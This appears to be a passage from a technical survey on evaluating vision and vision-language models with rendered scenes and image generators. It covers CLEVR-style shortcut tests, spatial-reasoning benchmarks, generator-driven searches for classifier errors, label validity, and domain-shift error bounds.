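A tester can measure how much a model gains from guessing by withholding the image. Johnson and colleagues trained a model on the questions alone. Its accuracy was about 12.5% on questions about colour, 33.3% on shape, and 50% on size and material, the same as random guessing. However, it scored 60% on questions about whether something exists. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the model used the length of the description as a clue, since a scene is less likely to contain a "large red cube" than a "red cube". On counting questions it scored 42%, only 10 percentage points below the best model with access to the images.

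That model used spatial attention, which gives more weight to some parts of the image. It was right on 93% of questions that asked for an object's property and involved one spatial relation, so it could usually find an object and identify its properties. But when it had to say whether two objects had the same size, colour, shape or material, it scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Most likely, it could identify the properties but not compare them.

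Another experiment tested whether models guessed answers from learned associations. In the training images, cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. For the test, Johnson and colleagues swapped the two sets of colours. The best model's accuracy on the colours of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%. Its accuracy stayed about the same on spheres, which had appeared in all eight colours, so the model could still recognise the colours but had learned to infer an object's colour partly from its shape.

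The most direct way to test a model's reasoning is to give it the scene graph instead of the image, so that its errors cannot come from misreading the image. Johnson and colleagues call this "perfect sight".

All these models were trained on CLEVR, so unfamiliar-looking images cannot explain their failures. A network trained on ImageNet photographs extracted the image features, but the rest of each model learned to use those features on CLEVR images. However, the results are weak evidence of how well the models would answer questions about photographs. Johnson and colleagues warn that a system built by hand for CLEVR's small world might score well but be useless elsewhere, and they recommend using CLEVR together with other datasets.

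### Question generators for vision-language models

A general vision-language model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini, takes images and text and answers in text. It has learned mostly from real images and text. Testers can give it generated questions without first training it on similar ones.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial457*, extended CLEVR's method to more realistic scenes. They placed 3D models of objects such as buses, wagons and aeroplanes against 224 outdoor backgrounds and wrote questions at five levels of difficulty. The easiest ask about one object. The hardest require both position and orientation, for example to decide what is on a wagon's right from the wagon's own point of view. These are some of the accuracies:

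| | One object | Position in the image | Orientation | Position and orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.05% | 33.47% | 18.99% | 19.41% |
| GPT-4o | 74.46% | 56.14% | 42.41% | 37.01% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.26% | 54.49% | 43.67% | 39.36% |
| PO3D-VQA | 86.46% | 80.64% | 81.40% | 71.06% |
| People | 89.97% | 84.95% | 84.95% | 79.94% |

PO3D-VQA is a specialised system that the researchers trained on 20,000 images and questions of the same kind. Its scores show that the images contain most of the information needed to answer the questions. GPT-4o scored 12 points lower than PO3D-VQA even on questions about one object, which involve no spatial reasoning, so some of its errors on the harder questions are probably errors of recognition. People missed one in ten of the easiest questions, which suggests that some answers are hard to see in the images.

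The generated objects faced every direction about equally often, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "front" more often than any other direction. Wang and colleagues also examined two collections of real images, in which over 70% of the objects faced mainly one way. Tests on such images might not reveal that a model tends to guess the usual direction.

Newer generators use language models for more of the steps. In *Scaling Spatial Reasoning in MLLMs through Programmatic Data Synthesis* (2025), language models write the questions and the code that computes the answers from a simulator's data. *Spatial-Zero* (2026) uses one component to propose a question and another to write a Blender program for the scene. A fixed geometric program then checks that the question has exactly one correct option. Both projects generate training data, but their methods could also produce tests. *Spatial-DISE*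 (2025) uses Blender to test whether a model can recognise a rotated shape. The correct option shows the original shape from a new viewpoint. The wrong options also change the viewpoint, so the model can't simply pick the most similar picture.

An answer can be correct for the scene but impossible to determine from the image, for instance when one object hides another. To avoid this, the generator in *Spatial Query Execution as Verifiable Rewards for Multi-step Spatial Reasoning* (2026) produces questions only about objects and relations that are distinguishable in the rendered image.

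### Testing the same scene in different forms

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) combined the tests for guessing, seeing and reasoning in one experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models judged whether statements about CLEVR-like scenes were true, for example that one object is taller than another, stands between two others or would fit through the gap between them.

In one scene, the three models had to judge whether a pink cube would fit in a gap. It would, because the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85. But the cube is closer to the camera, so in the picture it is 132 pixels wide and the gap is only 60. All three models answered that the cube would not fit. When they also received an overhead map of the scene, all three answered correctly.

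For each relation, Dan identified a shortcut that relies on the flat picture, such as comparing widths in pixels. The test is balanced so that the shortcut gives the right answer for exactly half of the statements. The shortcut gap is then

g = (accuracy where the shortcut is right) − (accuracy where the shortcut is wrong).

On 600 statements of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% when the shortcut gave the right answer and 61.0% when it gave the wrong one, a gap of 35.0 points. The gap was 21.3 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 24.7 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The next table shows overall accuracy when the models received the same scenes in different forms.

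| What the model received with the statement | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| The image | 86% | 78% | 82% |
| Positions and sizes as text | 96% | 92% | 93% |
| Positions and sizes, with exact definitions of the relations | 99.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The models did no better than chance without the image, so the wording of the questions did not reveal the answers. They made almost no mistakes when they had full information about the layout and the definitions, so they could do the reasoning. Most of the errors must therefore arise when the models work out the layout from the image.

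Some errors had other causes. The test counts an object as "between" two others only if the three are nearly in line, but the standard prompt does not include this rule. A model that uses "between" more loosely is marked wrong even if it perceives the scene perfectly. The missing rule explains much of the difference between the last two rows.

"Touching" is a problem because the shortcut fails only where one object partly hides another. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 10% of the contacts hidden behind other objects, which a person could not see either. Excluding "between" and "touching" reduces the gap to 11.7 points for Claude Opus 5.5, 27.2 for GPT-5.5 and 20.6 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

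The clearest evidence comes from the statements about fitting through a gap. When the shortcut gave the wrong answer, GPT-5.5 was right only 33% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 57% when Dan let it reason for longer, so the weakness depends partly on how the model is run.

When Dan placed objects at random, four of the five shortcuts gave the right answer for 82% to 99% of statements. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 96.0% when the shortcut was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. If shortcuts were right 90% of the time, its overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 96.0 + 0.1 × 61.0 = 92.5%, compared with 78.5% on the balanced test. The balanced test is good for detecting reliance on shortcuts, but the resulting errors are more common in it than they would be in random scenes.

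Dan found a similar pattern in photographs from CV-Bench, an existing test. The three models were 10 to 22 points less accurate when the object lower in the picture was further away, the reverse of the usual arrangement. This is good evidence that the rendering did not cause the reliance on shortcuts. The photographs only tested judgements of distance, though, so they do not confirm the results on gaps and widths.

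Dan also examined the internal states of two smaller open models from the Qwen3-VL family. A simple linear formula recovered the objects' positions on the ground from these states about as well as from exact pixel measurements. Yet the models made poor use of this depth information when they drew the scene from above, and their maps kept only 25% and 31% of the true depth relative to width.

### LychSim and the return of domain shift

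CueClash uses plain shapes on a grey floor. *LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator with more realistic scenes, built on Unreal Engine 5, software for making video games. A tester can use short Python commands to add or move objects in scenes made by artists. With each image, LychSim supplies the depth of every pixel, the outline and orientation of each object, and how much of each object is hidden. It can also generate difficult cases, such as unusual camera angles, heavily obscured objects or many similar objects close together.

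LychSim also supports worst-case search. In a demonstration, a policy moved the camera around an object to find views where Segment Anything, a network that outlines objects, did badly. Ma and colleagues show examples of the failures but do not report how often they occurred.

*UnrealSpace* (2026) presents Unreal3DSpace, a test built on LychSim with 24 scenes, including city streets, villages and factories. According to its supplement, *Unreal3DSpace* (2026), GPT-5 scored 51.0% on the spatial questions and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 51.3%. Both answered about two thirds of the location questions correctly but only 44% of the orientation questions. The models had particular trouble with distant or partly hidden objects and with questions that seemed to have several plausible answers, though those questions may themselves be flawed.

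To find out where errors arise, the researchers also built a system that turns each question into a program much like CLEVR's. Separate networks outline the objects and estimate their depth and orientation, and the program combines the results. Since the simulator provides the true values, a tester can check every step.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual Taxonomy*, used LychSim for a test that also includes photographs. They adapted CLEVR's question generator to ask about positions, materials and uses, for example which object could serve as a temporary stepstool. A scene description does not contain that kind of answer, so a language model first described the objects' properties and people checked the results. In a final check, people discarded 31.7% of the generated questions because of errors such as misidentified objects. The remaining questions cover 4,544 rendered images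 and 1,258 photographs. Five of the ten models had these scores:

| Model | Rendered images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.71% | 77.97% |
| GPT-5 | 49.63% | 70.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.78% | 51.65% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.50% | 36.55% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 31.14% | 56.15% |

These results are harder to interpret than those of the early CLEVR experiments. A model trained on CLEVR has learned from many images like those in the test, so a failure shows that it has not learned the task. A model trained on photographs may fail because it can't do the task or because the rendered images differ from its training images.

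Gemini 2.5 Pro's largest gap between photographs and rendered images was in matching a description to an object, one of the simpler tasks, where it scored 92.16% and 59.63%. Its scores on spatial questions were much closer, at 73.32% and 66.72%. The look of the renderings may explain the gap, but the two sets also show different scenes. The program chose camera positions at random, whereas photographers usually make sure the subject is easy to see.

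The gap also varies between models, so a developer who relies on rendered images may choose the wrong model for use on photographs. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored slightly higher than InternVL3.5-30B on rendered images but almost 20 points lower on photographs.

Other comparisons are more favourable to synthetic tests. Wang and colleagues asked about orientation in photographs of rooms, and GPT-4o scored 38.75%, close to its 42.41% on their rendered scenes. People scored 92.64% on the photographs, so the models did poorly on real images as well as rendered ones. *SpatiaLab*, which tests models on real-world scenes, also reports a large gap between models and people. InternVL3.5-72B scored 54.93% on its multiple-choice questions, while people scored 87.57%.

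*SYNCR* (2026) compared the rankings of 17 open models on synthetic and real videos. The rank correlations between its synthetic test and two tasks with real videos were 0.86 and 0.92, or 0.78 and 0.87 after adjusting for model size. The researchers caution that these correlations do not prove that the tests measure the same skill, because generally better models may do well on both.

Domain shift is less of a problem for measures such as Dan's shortcut gap, which compare a model's results on two sets of images from the same renderer. If the rendering makes all the images harder by about the same amount, subtracting one accuracy from the other cancels out the effect.

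## Image generators as a source of tests, and whether their labels are right

Image generators learn from photographs, so their test images look more like photographs than renderings do. *ImageNet-D* (2024) presents an object recognition test set made with the generator Stable Diffusion and deliberately weighted towards images that vision models get wrong. The images look much more natural than those in an earlier test set made by pasting cut-out objects onto new backgrounds.

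In return, the tester has less control and a less certain label. A generator given the word "lamp" usually produces a picture of one, but nothing in the program guarantees it. The tester wants images from p(x | y, z), the distribution of real images of category y under condition z, such as minivans in snow. The generator samples from q(x | y, z), which only approximates p(x | y, z), so its pictures may lack the snow, the minivan or both.

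### Searching for prompts that cause errors

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, describe a search that needs no prior guess about what might go wrong:

1. The generator Imagen draws many images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".
2. The classifier labels them, and the program keeps the ones it gets wrong.
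3. A captioning model describes these images, for example by noting that the fly is on a yellow flower.
4. The program adds the description to the prompt, generates new images and checks whether the failure rate rises.
5. It shortens the description to find the part that matters.

The table shows how often a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave a particular wrong label before and after the addition to the prompt.

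| Category | Addition to the prompt | Wrong label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | The background is green | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly | It is on a flower | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | It is in a net | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

Measuring the lowest of these rates took 9.1 million generated images of cats. The search does not necessarily find the worst prompt. Wiles and colleagues later tried images of cats walking in snow, and the classifier labelled these as snow leopards five times as often as it did images of cats on a green background.

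Imagen could have caused some of these failures. Bees and flowers often appear together in pictures, so Imagen may sometimes draw a bee when the prompt asks for a fly on a flower, and the classifier would then be right. This is probably not the main cause, because a stronger network, ViT-B/8, labelled only 0.0027% of such images "bee", and it would presumably have recognised real bees. Wiles and colleagues also collected 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search. ResNet-50 mistook two of the flies on flowers for bees, but none of the ordinary flies. For crayfish, "chainlink fence" errors rose from zero to four when the animals were in nets.

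A larger check was less favourable. The search had found 36 further pairs of correct and wrong labels, and Wiles and colleagues downloaded 100 photographs for each description. The rate of "hummingbird" errors for robins rose from 1.1% to 10.3% when the bird was flying, but only six of the 36 pairs produced the expected error in even one photograph. They suggest that 100 photographs were too few for the others. That is plausible for an error rate of 1%, but the classifier had called 42% of generated white, fluffy feather boas Maltese dogs, and 75% of generated white envelopes with a red dot ping-pong balls. Errors that common should have appeared dozens of times in 100 photographs, so either the photographs did not match the descriptions or the generated images were misleading.

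This search also depends on which images the generator produces. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, examined 100 combinations of car colour, car type and background. With the prompt "An image of a car", Stable Diffusion produced some of them less than once in 10,000 images. When the prompts named every combination in turn, each combination made up at least 0.5% of the images.

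Their method, PromptAttack, therefore starts from a list of conditions. For minivans, the list covered viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. PromptAttack tested 1,230 of them, chosen so that every combination of values for any three properties appeared at least once. It generated 16 images for each and ranked the combinations by the classifier's median loss. The median hardly changes if a few pictures lack a minivan, whereas the mean could rise greatly.

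One of the worst prompts for several classifiers was "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". VGG16 classified 25% of these images as snowplows, and a vision transformer classified 30% that way. Changing only one property at a time did not cause the transformer to misclassify the images, so the error depends on a combination of properties. Testers also look for such interactions when they use renderers.

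ConvNeXt-B made the same mistake on only 1% of the images, which Metzen and colleagues take as evidence that the images do show minivans. They then found 16 real photographs that fitted the description. VGG16 classified eight of them as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B classified six as snowplows. The generated images revealed a real weakness but greatly understated it for ConvNeXt-B. Sixteen photographs is a small sample, but the 95% Wilson interval for ConvNeXt-B's error rate is about 18% to 61%, still far above 1%.

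Metzen and colleagues also planted known errors in classifiers to see whether the search would find them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked much better than the newer versions 2 and 2.1, which they attribute to its images matching the prompts more closely. Reducing the generation steps to five made the images visibly worse but did little harm to the search, so the right content mattered more than image quality.

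### Editing one attribute of a photograph

A tester who starts from a real photograph already has a label that people have checked. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, change one attribute of the photograph and keep the label:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph.
2. A language model changes one aspect of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture, such as a painting.
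3. A filter discards the new caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the photograph's label.
4. Stable Diffusion works backwards from the photograph to noise from which it can reproduce the picture. It then generates a new picture from that noise with the new caption, reusing some of its internal calculations to preserve the layout.
5. Two more filters check whether the picture changed in the intended way.
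6. The model under test labels both pictures, and the average drop in accuracy measures its sensitivity to that kind of change.

The filters in step 5 use CLIP, a network that converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. Let E(x) and E(x′) be the lists for the old and new pictures, and E(c) and E(c′) those for the captions. One filter computes

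s = cos( E(x′) − E(x), E(c′) − E(c) ),

which is high if the picture changed in the same direction as the caption. The program keeps the picture if s is above a threshold. (The paper prints the formula as 1 minus this cosine, which would keep the worst edits and is presumably a slip.) The other filter requires the new picture to match the new caption better than the old one.

Prabhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell consistently across a range of ImageNet classifiers. In one example, a ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled, but its prediction depended heavily on the dogs' breed.

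The method relies on its filters to keep the labels right. One sample edit changes "hockey puck" to "basketball", which would make the label wrong for a photograph from the hockey puck category. The word filter is meant to catch such cases. Neither of the CLIP filters directly checks that the labelled object is still in the picture, so an edit that turns huskies into poodles could pass even if it also distorts the sled beyond recognition.

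### Label validity

A generated image's label is valid if the image shows what the label says. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) divides this into two checks. The first is whether a person can confidently assign the image to any of the task's categories, and the second is whether that category is the intended one. A house number labelled 5 that everyone reads as 1 passes the first check but fails the second. Realism is separate, because people can recognise a dog in a very unrealistic picture. *Dataset Interfaces* (2023) adds that the image must show the condition the tester asked for, such as a beach.

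Labels can fail in several ways:

- **The object is missing.** When Wiles and colleagues asked for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, one picture contained the lemon but no visible saltshaker.
- **The object belongs to another category.** A generated 5 may look like a 1.
- **There are several objects.** A picture of a crayfish in a net shows both, but an ImageNet image has only one label, so a model that names the other object counts as wrong.
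- **The prompt is ambiguous.** A "walking stick" can be a cane or an insect.
- **The condition is absent.** If the minivan is there but the snow is not, a failure may be real, but the tester will blame the wrong condition.

Wiles and colleagues report that 1.45% of the images their generator made from unambiguous prompts showed the wrong object. Metzen and colleagues used CLIP to check whether images matched the requested conditions, and it found the requested colour, background and type of car in about 89% of them.

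If a classifier correctly identifies what is drawn in the 1.45% of images that show the wrong object, and errs on only 0.5% of the valid images, about three quarters of its recorded failures are false alarms.

Among images that a search has selected for causing errors, the share with wrong labels can be far higher. Riccio and Tonella ran five programs that alter or generate images until a classifier gives the wrong answer. They asked 220 people to classify the results, with two people judging each image. The two programs that used learned generators, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, gave these results:

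| Program and type of image | Recognisable as some category | Of these, still the intended category |
|---|---|---|
| Sinvad, handwritten digits | 100% | 58% |
| Sinvad, house numbers | 90% | 9% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet photographs | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations, handwritten digits | 99% | 54% |
| Feature Perturbations, house numbers | 81% | 46% |
| Feature Perturbations, ImageNet photographs | 100% | 100% |

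For house numbers, only about 8% of Sinvad's apparent failures were genuine. Most of the other images looked like proper house numbers, but the 5 had become a different digit. Riccio and Tonella left out images that the two people disagreed about, which were about a quarter of the house numbers, so the true figures may be worse. The ImageNet rows are weak evidence because they cover only 20 images per program, all meant to show pizza.

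These generators are older than Stable Diffusion and do not use prompts, so the exact rates don't apply to it. The same cause is still present because any such search can succeed by changing what the picture shows.

Automatic filters are a partial solution. Riccio and Tonella tested two that learn to reproduce the classifier's training images and reject any new image they reproduce badly. Their verdicts matched people's judgements of whether an image was recognisable 78% of the time. But the filters accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers because they looked like house numbers, even though nearly all had the wrong label. They also accepted every ImageNet image, including four that people said showed no real object. Metzen and colleagues conclude that only an independent judge of the true category, such as a person, can reliably identify false alarms.

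### How far wrong labels can shift an error rate

Suppose 8 of 100 generated images have the wrong label, and a model's answers differ from the labels on 12 of the 100, which are recorded as failures.

If the model correctly names what is in all 8 mislabelled images, the test counts 8 correct answers as failures. Only 4 of the 12 failures are genuine, and the true error rate is 4%. At the other extreme, the model gives the same wrong answer as the label on all 8 images. The test counts these errors as successes, all 12 recorded failures are genuine, and the true error rate is 20%. For an apparent error rate r and a share m of wrong labels, with m no larger than r, the true rate e lies in the range

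r − m ≤ e ≤ r + m.

Some mislabelled images show nothing recognisable, so they have no correct answer and it makes more sense to discard them. The model makes between 4 and 12 errors on the remaining 92 images, an error rate between 4.3% and 13.0%.

Reviewing the 12 failures by hand narrows this range to a single figure. If 5 of them have wrong labels, the model made 7 genuine errors on the 92 valid images, an error rate of 7.6%. The other 3 wrong labels are among the recorded successes, so reviewers will find them only if they check some successes too.

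### Fitting a generator to the test set

A generator can also help when a real test set exists but contains very few cases from some groups. van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, propose a method called 3S Testing for tabular data, in which each row describes, for example, a patient or a bank customer:

1. They train a generator, CTGAN, on the real test set.
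2. They use it to generate many rows for the group of interest, such as older people of one ethnicity.
3. The model under test makes a prediction for each row, and the program compares it with the outcome that CTGAN generated for that row.
4. To estimate the uncertainty, they can repeat this with several separately trained generators and see how much the results vary.

The generator adds no information beyond the real test set, but it can still improve the estimate of a model's accuracy on a small group. If the model is 80% accurate and the group has 20 real rows, the standard error from those rows alone is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. The generator learns from all the rows, including patterns that small groups share with larger ones, such as how income rises with education. Its estimate varies less, but it will be biased if the small group does not follow those patterns.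 The method helps when the reduction in variance is larger than the squared bias.

Van Breugel and colleagues experimented on five medical and financial datasets. They split the data in the proportions of 8,400 rows for training, 2,100 for testing and 19,600 to closely approximate the true accuracy, and repeated this ten times with different test sets. For groups defined by two features, such as young women, the average error of the estimate was 11.90 with 3S Testing and 20.29 with the real test set alone.

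If these are percentage points of accuracy, the second figure is surprisingly high. Van Breugel and colleagues counted only groups with at least 100 rows, and in a group of 100, chance alone would cause an average error of at most about 4 points. Small samples therefore don't seem to explain most of the 20 points.

In a comparison of generators, they also report the errors of 3S Testing for five ethnic groups separately:

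| Group's share of the data | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 86% | 0.28 |
| 9% | 17.64 |
| 3% | 2.96 |
| 1% | 1.14 |
| 1% | 1.03 |

3S Testing's estimates were very good for the smallest groups, where real data are scarcest. But for the second-largest group, they were much worse than estimates from the real data alone. That group would have about 190 rows in a test set of 2,100, which should be enough to keep the average error to 3 points or less. 3S Testing's error was 17.64, and it was consistent, with a reported spread of only 0.29. An ensemble of generators might not reveal such an error, because generators that learn from the same rows may all make it.

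3S Testing can also predict how a model will perform on a different population. Van Breugel and colleagues trained models on prostate cancer patients in the United States and predicted their accuracy on British patients, using only the British distribution of a few features. The predictions were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 25.8 when they assumed accuracy would be the same as in the United States. The predictions were much less accurate when they used the British distribution of only one feature.

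For groups with fewer than ten real rows, the uncertainty intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, and van Breugel and colleagues recommend collecting more data. Labels are also harder to check for generated rows than for images, because nobody can look at a row and tell whether such a person would earn more than $50,000 a year. The only real test is to compare the results with more real data.

### Biases that the generator and the model share

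Many image generators and vision models learn from pictures on the web, so the same cases may be missing from both. One sign of this is that generated images can be too easy to classify. ResNet-50 failed on 0.11% of the Persian cats, 0.48% of the flies and 0.93% of the crayfish that Wiles and colleagues generated with Imagen from plain prompts. It failed on 16%, 8% and 18% of the ImageNet test photographs in the same categories. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen draws more typical examples. ImageNet's training set includes a photograph of a lawnmower falling from the sky, which a generator would hardly ever produce from the word "lawnmower".

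Image generators produce other cases too often. About 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 in nature. A classifier that had trouble with blue crayfish would seem much worse than it is.

Associations shared by the generator and the classifier can also hide failures. Suppose both were trained on images that show cows almost only on grass. If a tester asks for a cow on a beach, the generator may put grass around the cow. The classifier then recognises the cow easily, and the test wrongly counts this as a success on beaches. Metzen and colleagues raise a similar concern that if a generator cannot produce images of people from a marginalised group, the test will not reveal that a classifier works badly for them.

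The same problem affects automatic judges. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses part of CLIP to process prompts, so CLIP cannot independently check whether the pictures match the prompts. If CLIP represents two kinds of car in nearly the same way, the generator may draw the wrong one and a filter that uses CLIP may accept it.

A second generator helps to rule out peculiarities of the first. Wiles and colleagues repeated two of their tests with DALL·E 2, drawing 30 images per prompt. ResNet-50 labelled nine of the flies on flowers as bees, but none of the ordinary flies. The failure therefore did not depend on Imagen, but both generators may have learned the same association from similar pictures, so real photographs are a better check.

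### Vehicles seen from the air

Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, used the newer generator Imagen 3 to look for weaknesses in programs that detect vehicles in aerial photographs. They drew combinations of scene type, season, weather and vehicles at random, and GPT-5 turned each one into a prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each picture with the scene, season and weather it actually showed. This is a useful safeguard because Imagen 3 may leave out something the prompt asked for, such as snow.

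Imagen 3 also edited pictures to add examples of rare conditions. Some edits failed because it left vehicles it should have removed, did not change the weather, or altered the cars when only the weather should have changed. Editing made the mix of scene types and seasons more even but the mix of weather less even, perhaps because Imagen 3 cannot produce some combinations. The final set had 5,453 images.

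A detector has to locate each vehicle, so the test also needs a box around every one. Two vision-language models proposed 53,885 boxes, and human reviewers approved 58.5% of them. The reviewers could only accept or reject boxes, so any vehicle that both models missed stayed unlabelled, and a detector that found it would lose points.

Panev and colleagues trained three kinds of vehicle detector on each of three collections of real aerial images, making nine detectors. They scored each by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the vehicles with fewer false detections, and is 100% for a perfect result. All nine scored lower in urban scenes than on the whole test set, seven scored lower in industrial scenes, and two scored lower in desert scenes.

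To check these findings against real images, Panev and colleagues collected 2,284 aerial photographs of Miami, 2,000 of industrial Los Angeles and 2,000 of desert near Phoenix. They added the photographs of each detector's weak scene types to its training data. Average precision rose in all nine cases, by 0.9 to 13.4 points. In a comparison using one of the three collections, adding the same number of randomly chosen images from other datasets instead made two of the three kinds of detector worse in most scenes.

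Panev and colleagues found that real photographs of cities improved detectors' performance on generated images of cities, so the real and generated images must have something in common. They conclude that the synthetic test predicts real weaknesses. The evidence for this is indirect, because they measured the gains on the generated images and did not show that the original detectors were weak on real cities.

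Another possible explanation is that retraining taught the detectors which vehicles the labelling process tends to label, since the same two models and review process produced the boxes for both the added photographs and the generated test images. The scores fit this explanation, as their range narrowed from 80.9–94.2% before retraining to 92.3–96.1% afterwards. A more direct check would be to run the original nine detectors on the labelled photographs of Miami and see whether they do worse there than on other real scenes.

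## Why domain shift makes models trained on real data harder to test

Suppose a tester takes a classifier trained on photographs and tests it with a rendered image of a bus lying on its side. Both the bus's position and the rendering differ from the training photographs, so if the classifier gets the label wrong, either could be the cause.

### Two possible causes of one failure

The argument runs as follows:

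1. A model usually makes more errors on inputs that differ from its training data.
2. A simulated test deliberately includes unusual scenes.
3. If the model learned from the same renderer's images, only the scene has changed, so the tester can attribute the extra errors to the scene.
4. If the model learned from photographs, the source of the images has changed too, and a wrong answer does not show which change caused it.

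Comparing renderings with each other removes part of the doubt. If the classifier recognises a rendered bus that is upright but not one that is overturned, the look of the renderings is not enough to cause the failure. But the two changes may interact, as dim light and clutter did in the example of the mug. The classifier might cope with rendered buses and with overturned buses, yet fail on buses that are both. Four error rates are involved:

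| | Photographs | Renderings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | Known from the usual test set | The tester can measure it |
| Unusual scenes | Unknown | The tester can measure it |

The developers want to know how much the model's error rate rises on photographs, but the simulator shows how much it rises on renderings. For a model that is only ever given renderings, the simulator measures the increase the developers want to know.

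In their paper on face recognition, Ruiz and colleagues say that testing models trained on real data is harder than what Shu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues did, because the domain shift "has to be described and overcome".

Shu and colleagues trained and tested their networks on images from the same Blender set-up, and they describe no earlier training on photographs. The renderer therefore could not have caused the failures that the examiner found from above and below after they left high and low viewpoints out of the training images.

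Domain shift applies less clearly to Zeng and colleagues' networks. These were trained on ImageNet photographs and then on 500 renderings per category, with 40 passes through the renderings. The look of the renderings was therefore familiar when the networks were tested. But the networks may still have relied on features learned from the photographs, such as fine texture, which could cause errors on smooth rendered surfaces.

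It is also unclear whether Zeng and colleagues retrained the networks before their second experiment, which used Blender instead of the differentiable renderer. If they did not, the networks were trained on images from one renderer and tested on images from another. AlexNet's accuracy on ordinary test images was 65.89% with Blender and 73.59% with the differentiable renderer, and ResNet-34's was 68.88% and 79.35%. The change of renderer could explain the lower scores, but so could the change in viewpoints, because the Blender images showed the objects from any angle within a half-circle, whereas the earlier ones used four fixed viewpoints.

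### A bound on the real error rate

A natural response is to measure how different the two sources are and allow for the difference. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound of this kind for tasks with two categories, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". With simulated images as the source of the known error rate and real images as the target, it is

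R_p(f) ≤ R_q(f) + d₁(q, p) + D.

Here R_p(f) and R_q(f) are the model's error rates on real and simulated images. The distance between the two distributions is

d₁(q, p) = 2 × max over B of | q(B) − p(B) |,

where B can be any set of images, and q(B) and p(B) are the probabilities that a simulated or a real image belongs to it. The distance runs from 0 to 2. The last term, D, measures disagreement about labels. If y_q(x) is the label that the simulator's rule would give to image x and y_p(x) is the label that the real rule would give, then

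D = min { E_q |y_q(x) − y_p(x)|, E_p |y_q(x) − y_p(x)| }.

D is zero if the two rules always agree, and Ben-David and colleagues expect it to be small.

The proof starts from the simulated error rate and makes two replacements. Replacing the simulator's labels with those of the real rule changes the error rate by at most their average disagreement on the simulated images. Replacing the simulated images with real ones then changes it by at most d₁, because the model's error on any single image lies between 0 and 1. If the replacements are made in the other order, the disagreement is averaged over the real images instead, and the bound uses the smaller average.

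*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) gives a simpler version that works for any number of categories:

R_p(f) ≤ R_q(f) + V.

V is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of labelled images, so it ranges from 0 to 1. It needs no separate term for labels, because any difference in labelling already counts as a difference between the distributions.

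### Why the bound is empty for most simulators

A program that classifies images as renderings or photographs gives a minimum for V. Let B be the set of images it labels as renderings. If its accuracy on an equal mixture of the two is a, then q(B) − p(B) = 2a − 1, so V is at least 2a − 1. The table shows how this minimum affects the bound when the simulated error rate is 5%.

| Accuracy of the sorting program | V is at least | The bound on the real error rate is at least |
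|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 5% |
| 55% | 0.10 | 15% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 55% |
| 100% | 1 | 105% |

The last bound is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Most renderings are easy to tell from photographs, which puts them close to the bottom row. Using d₁ instead of V would raise the bound in that row to 205%.

Ben-David and colleagues themselves raise two objections to d₁. Nobody can estimate it accurately from a limited number of examples without further assumptions about the distributions. It is also stricter than necessary, because it considers every possible set of images, including sets unrelated to a classifier's errors. They therefore propose a distance that considers only sets on which two classifiers of a given type disagree. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), this distance is never larger than d₁, and it can be estimated from samples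 if the type of classifier is not too complex.

The improvement may still not be enough. In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues approximated this distance for Amazon product reviews, where the task was to decide whether a review was positive. They trained a simple classifier to tell reviews of one product type from reviews of another, and scaled the distance so that 1 meant perfect separation. The distance from clothing reviews was 0.336 for kitchen appliances, 0.447 for electronics, 0.715 for DVDs and 0.78 for books. Their simplified bound adds this distance to the error rate. A classifier that judged every book review correctly would thus have an error bound of 78% on clothing reviews, although guessing would be wrong only about half the time. Blitzer and colleagues use the bound to compare sources of training data, and say that their plots of it are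 not meant as numerical estimates of the error. More distant sources did lead to more errors.

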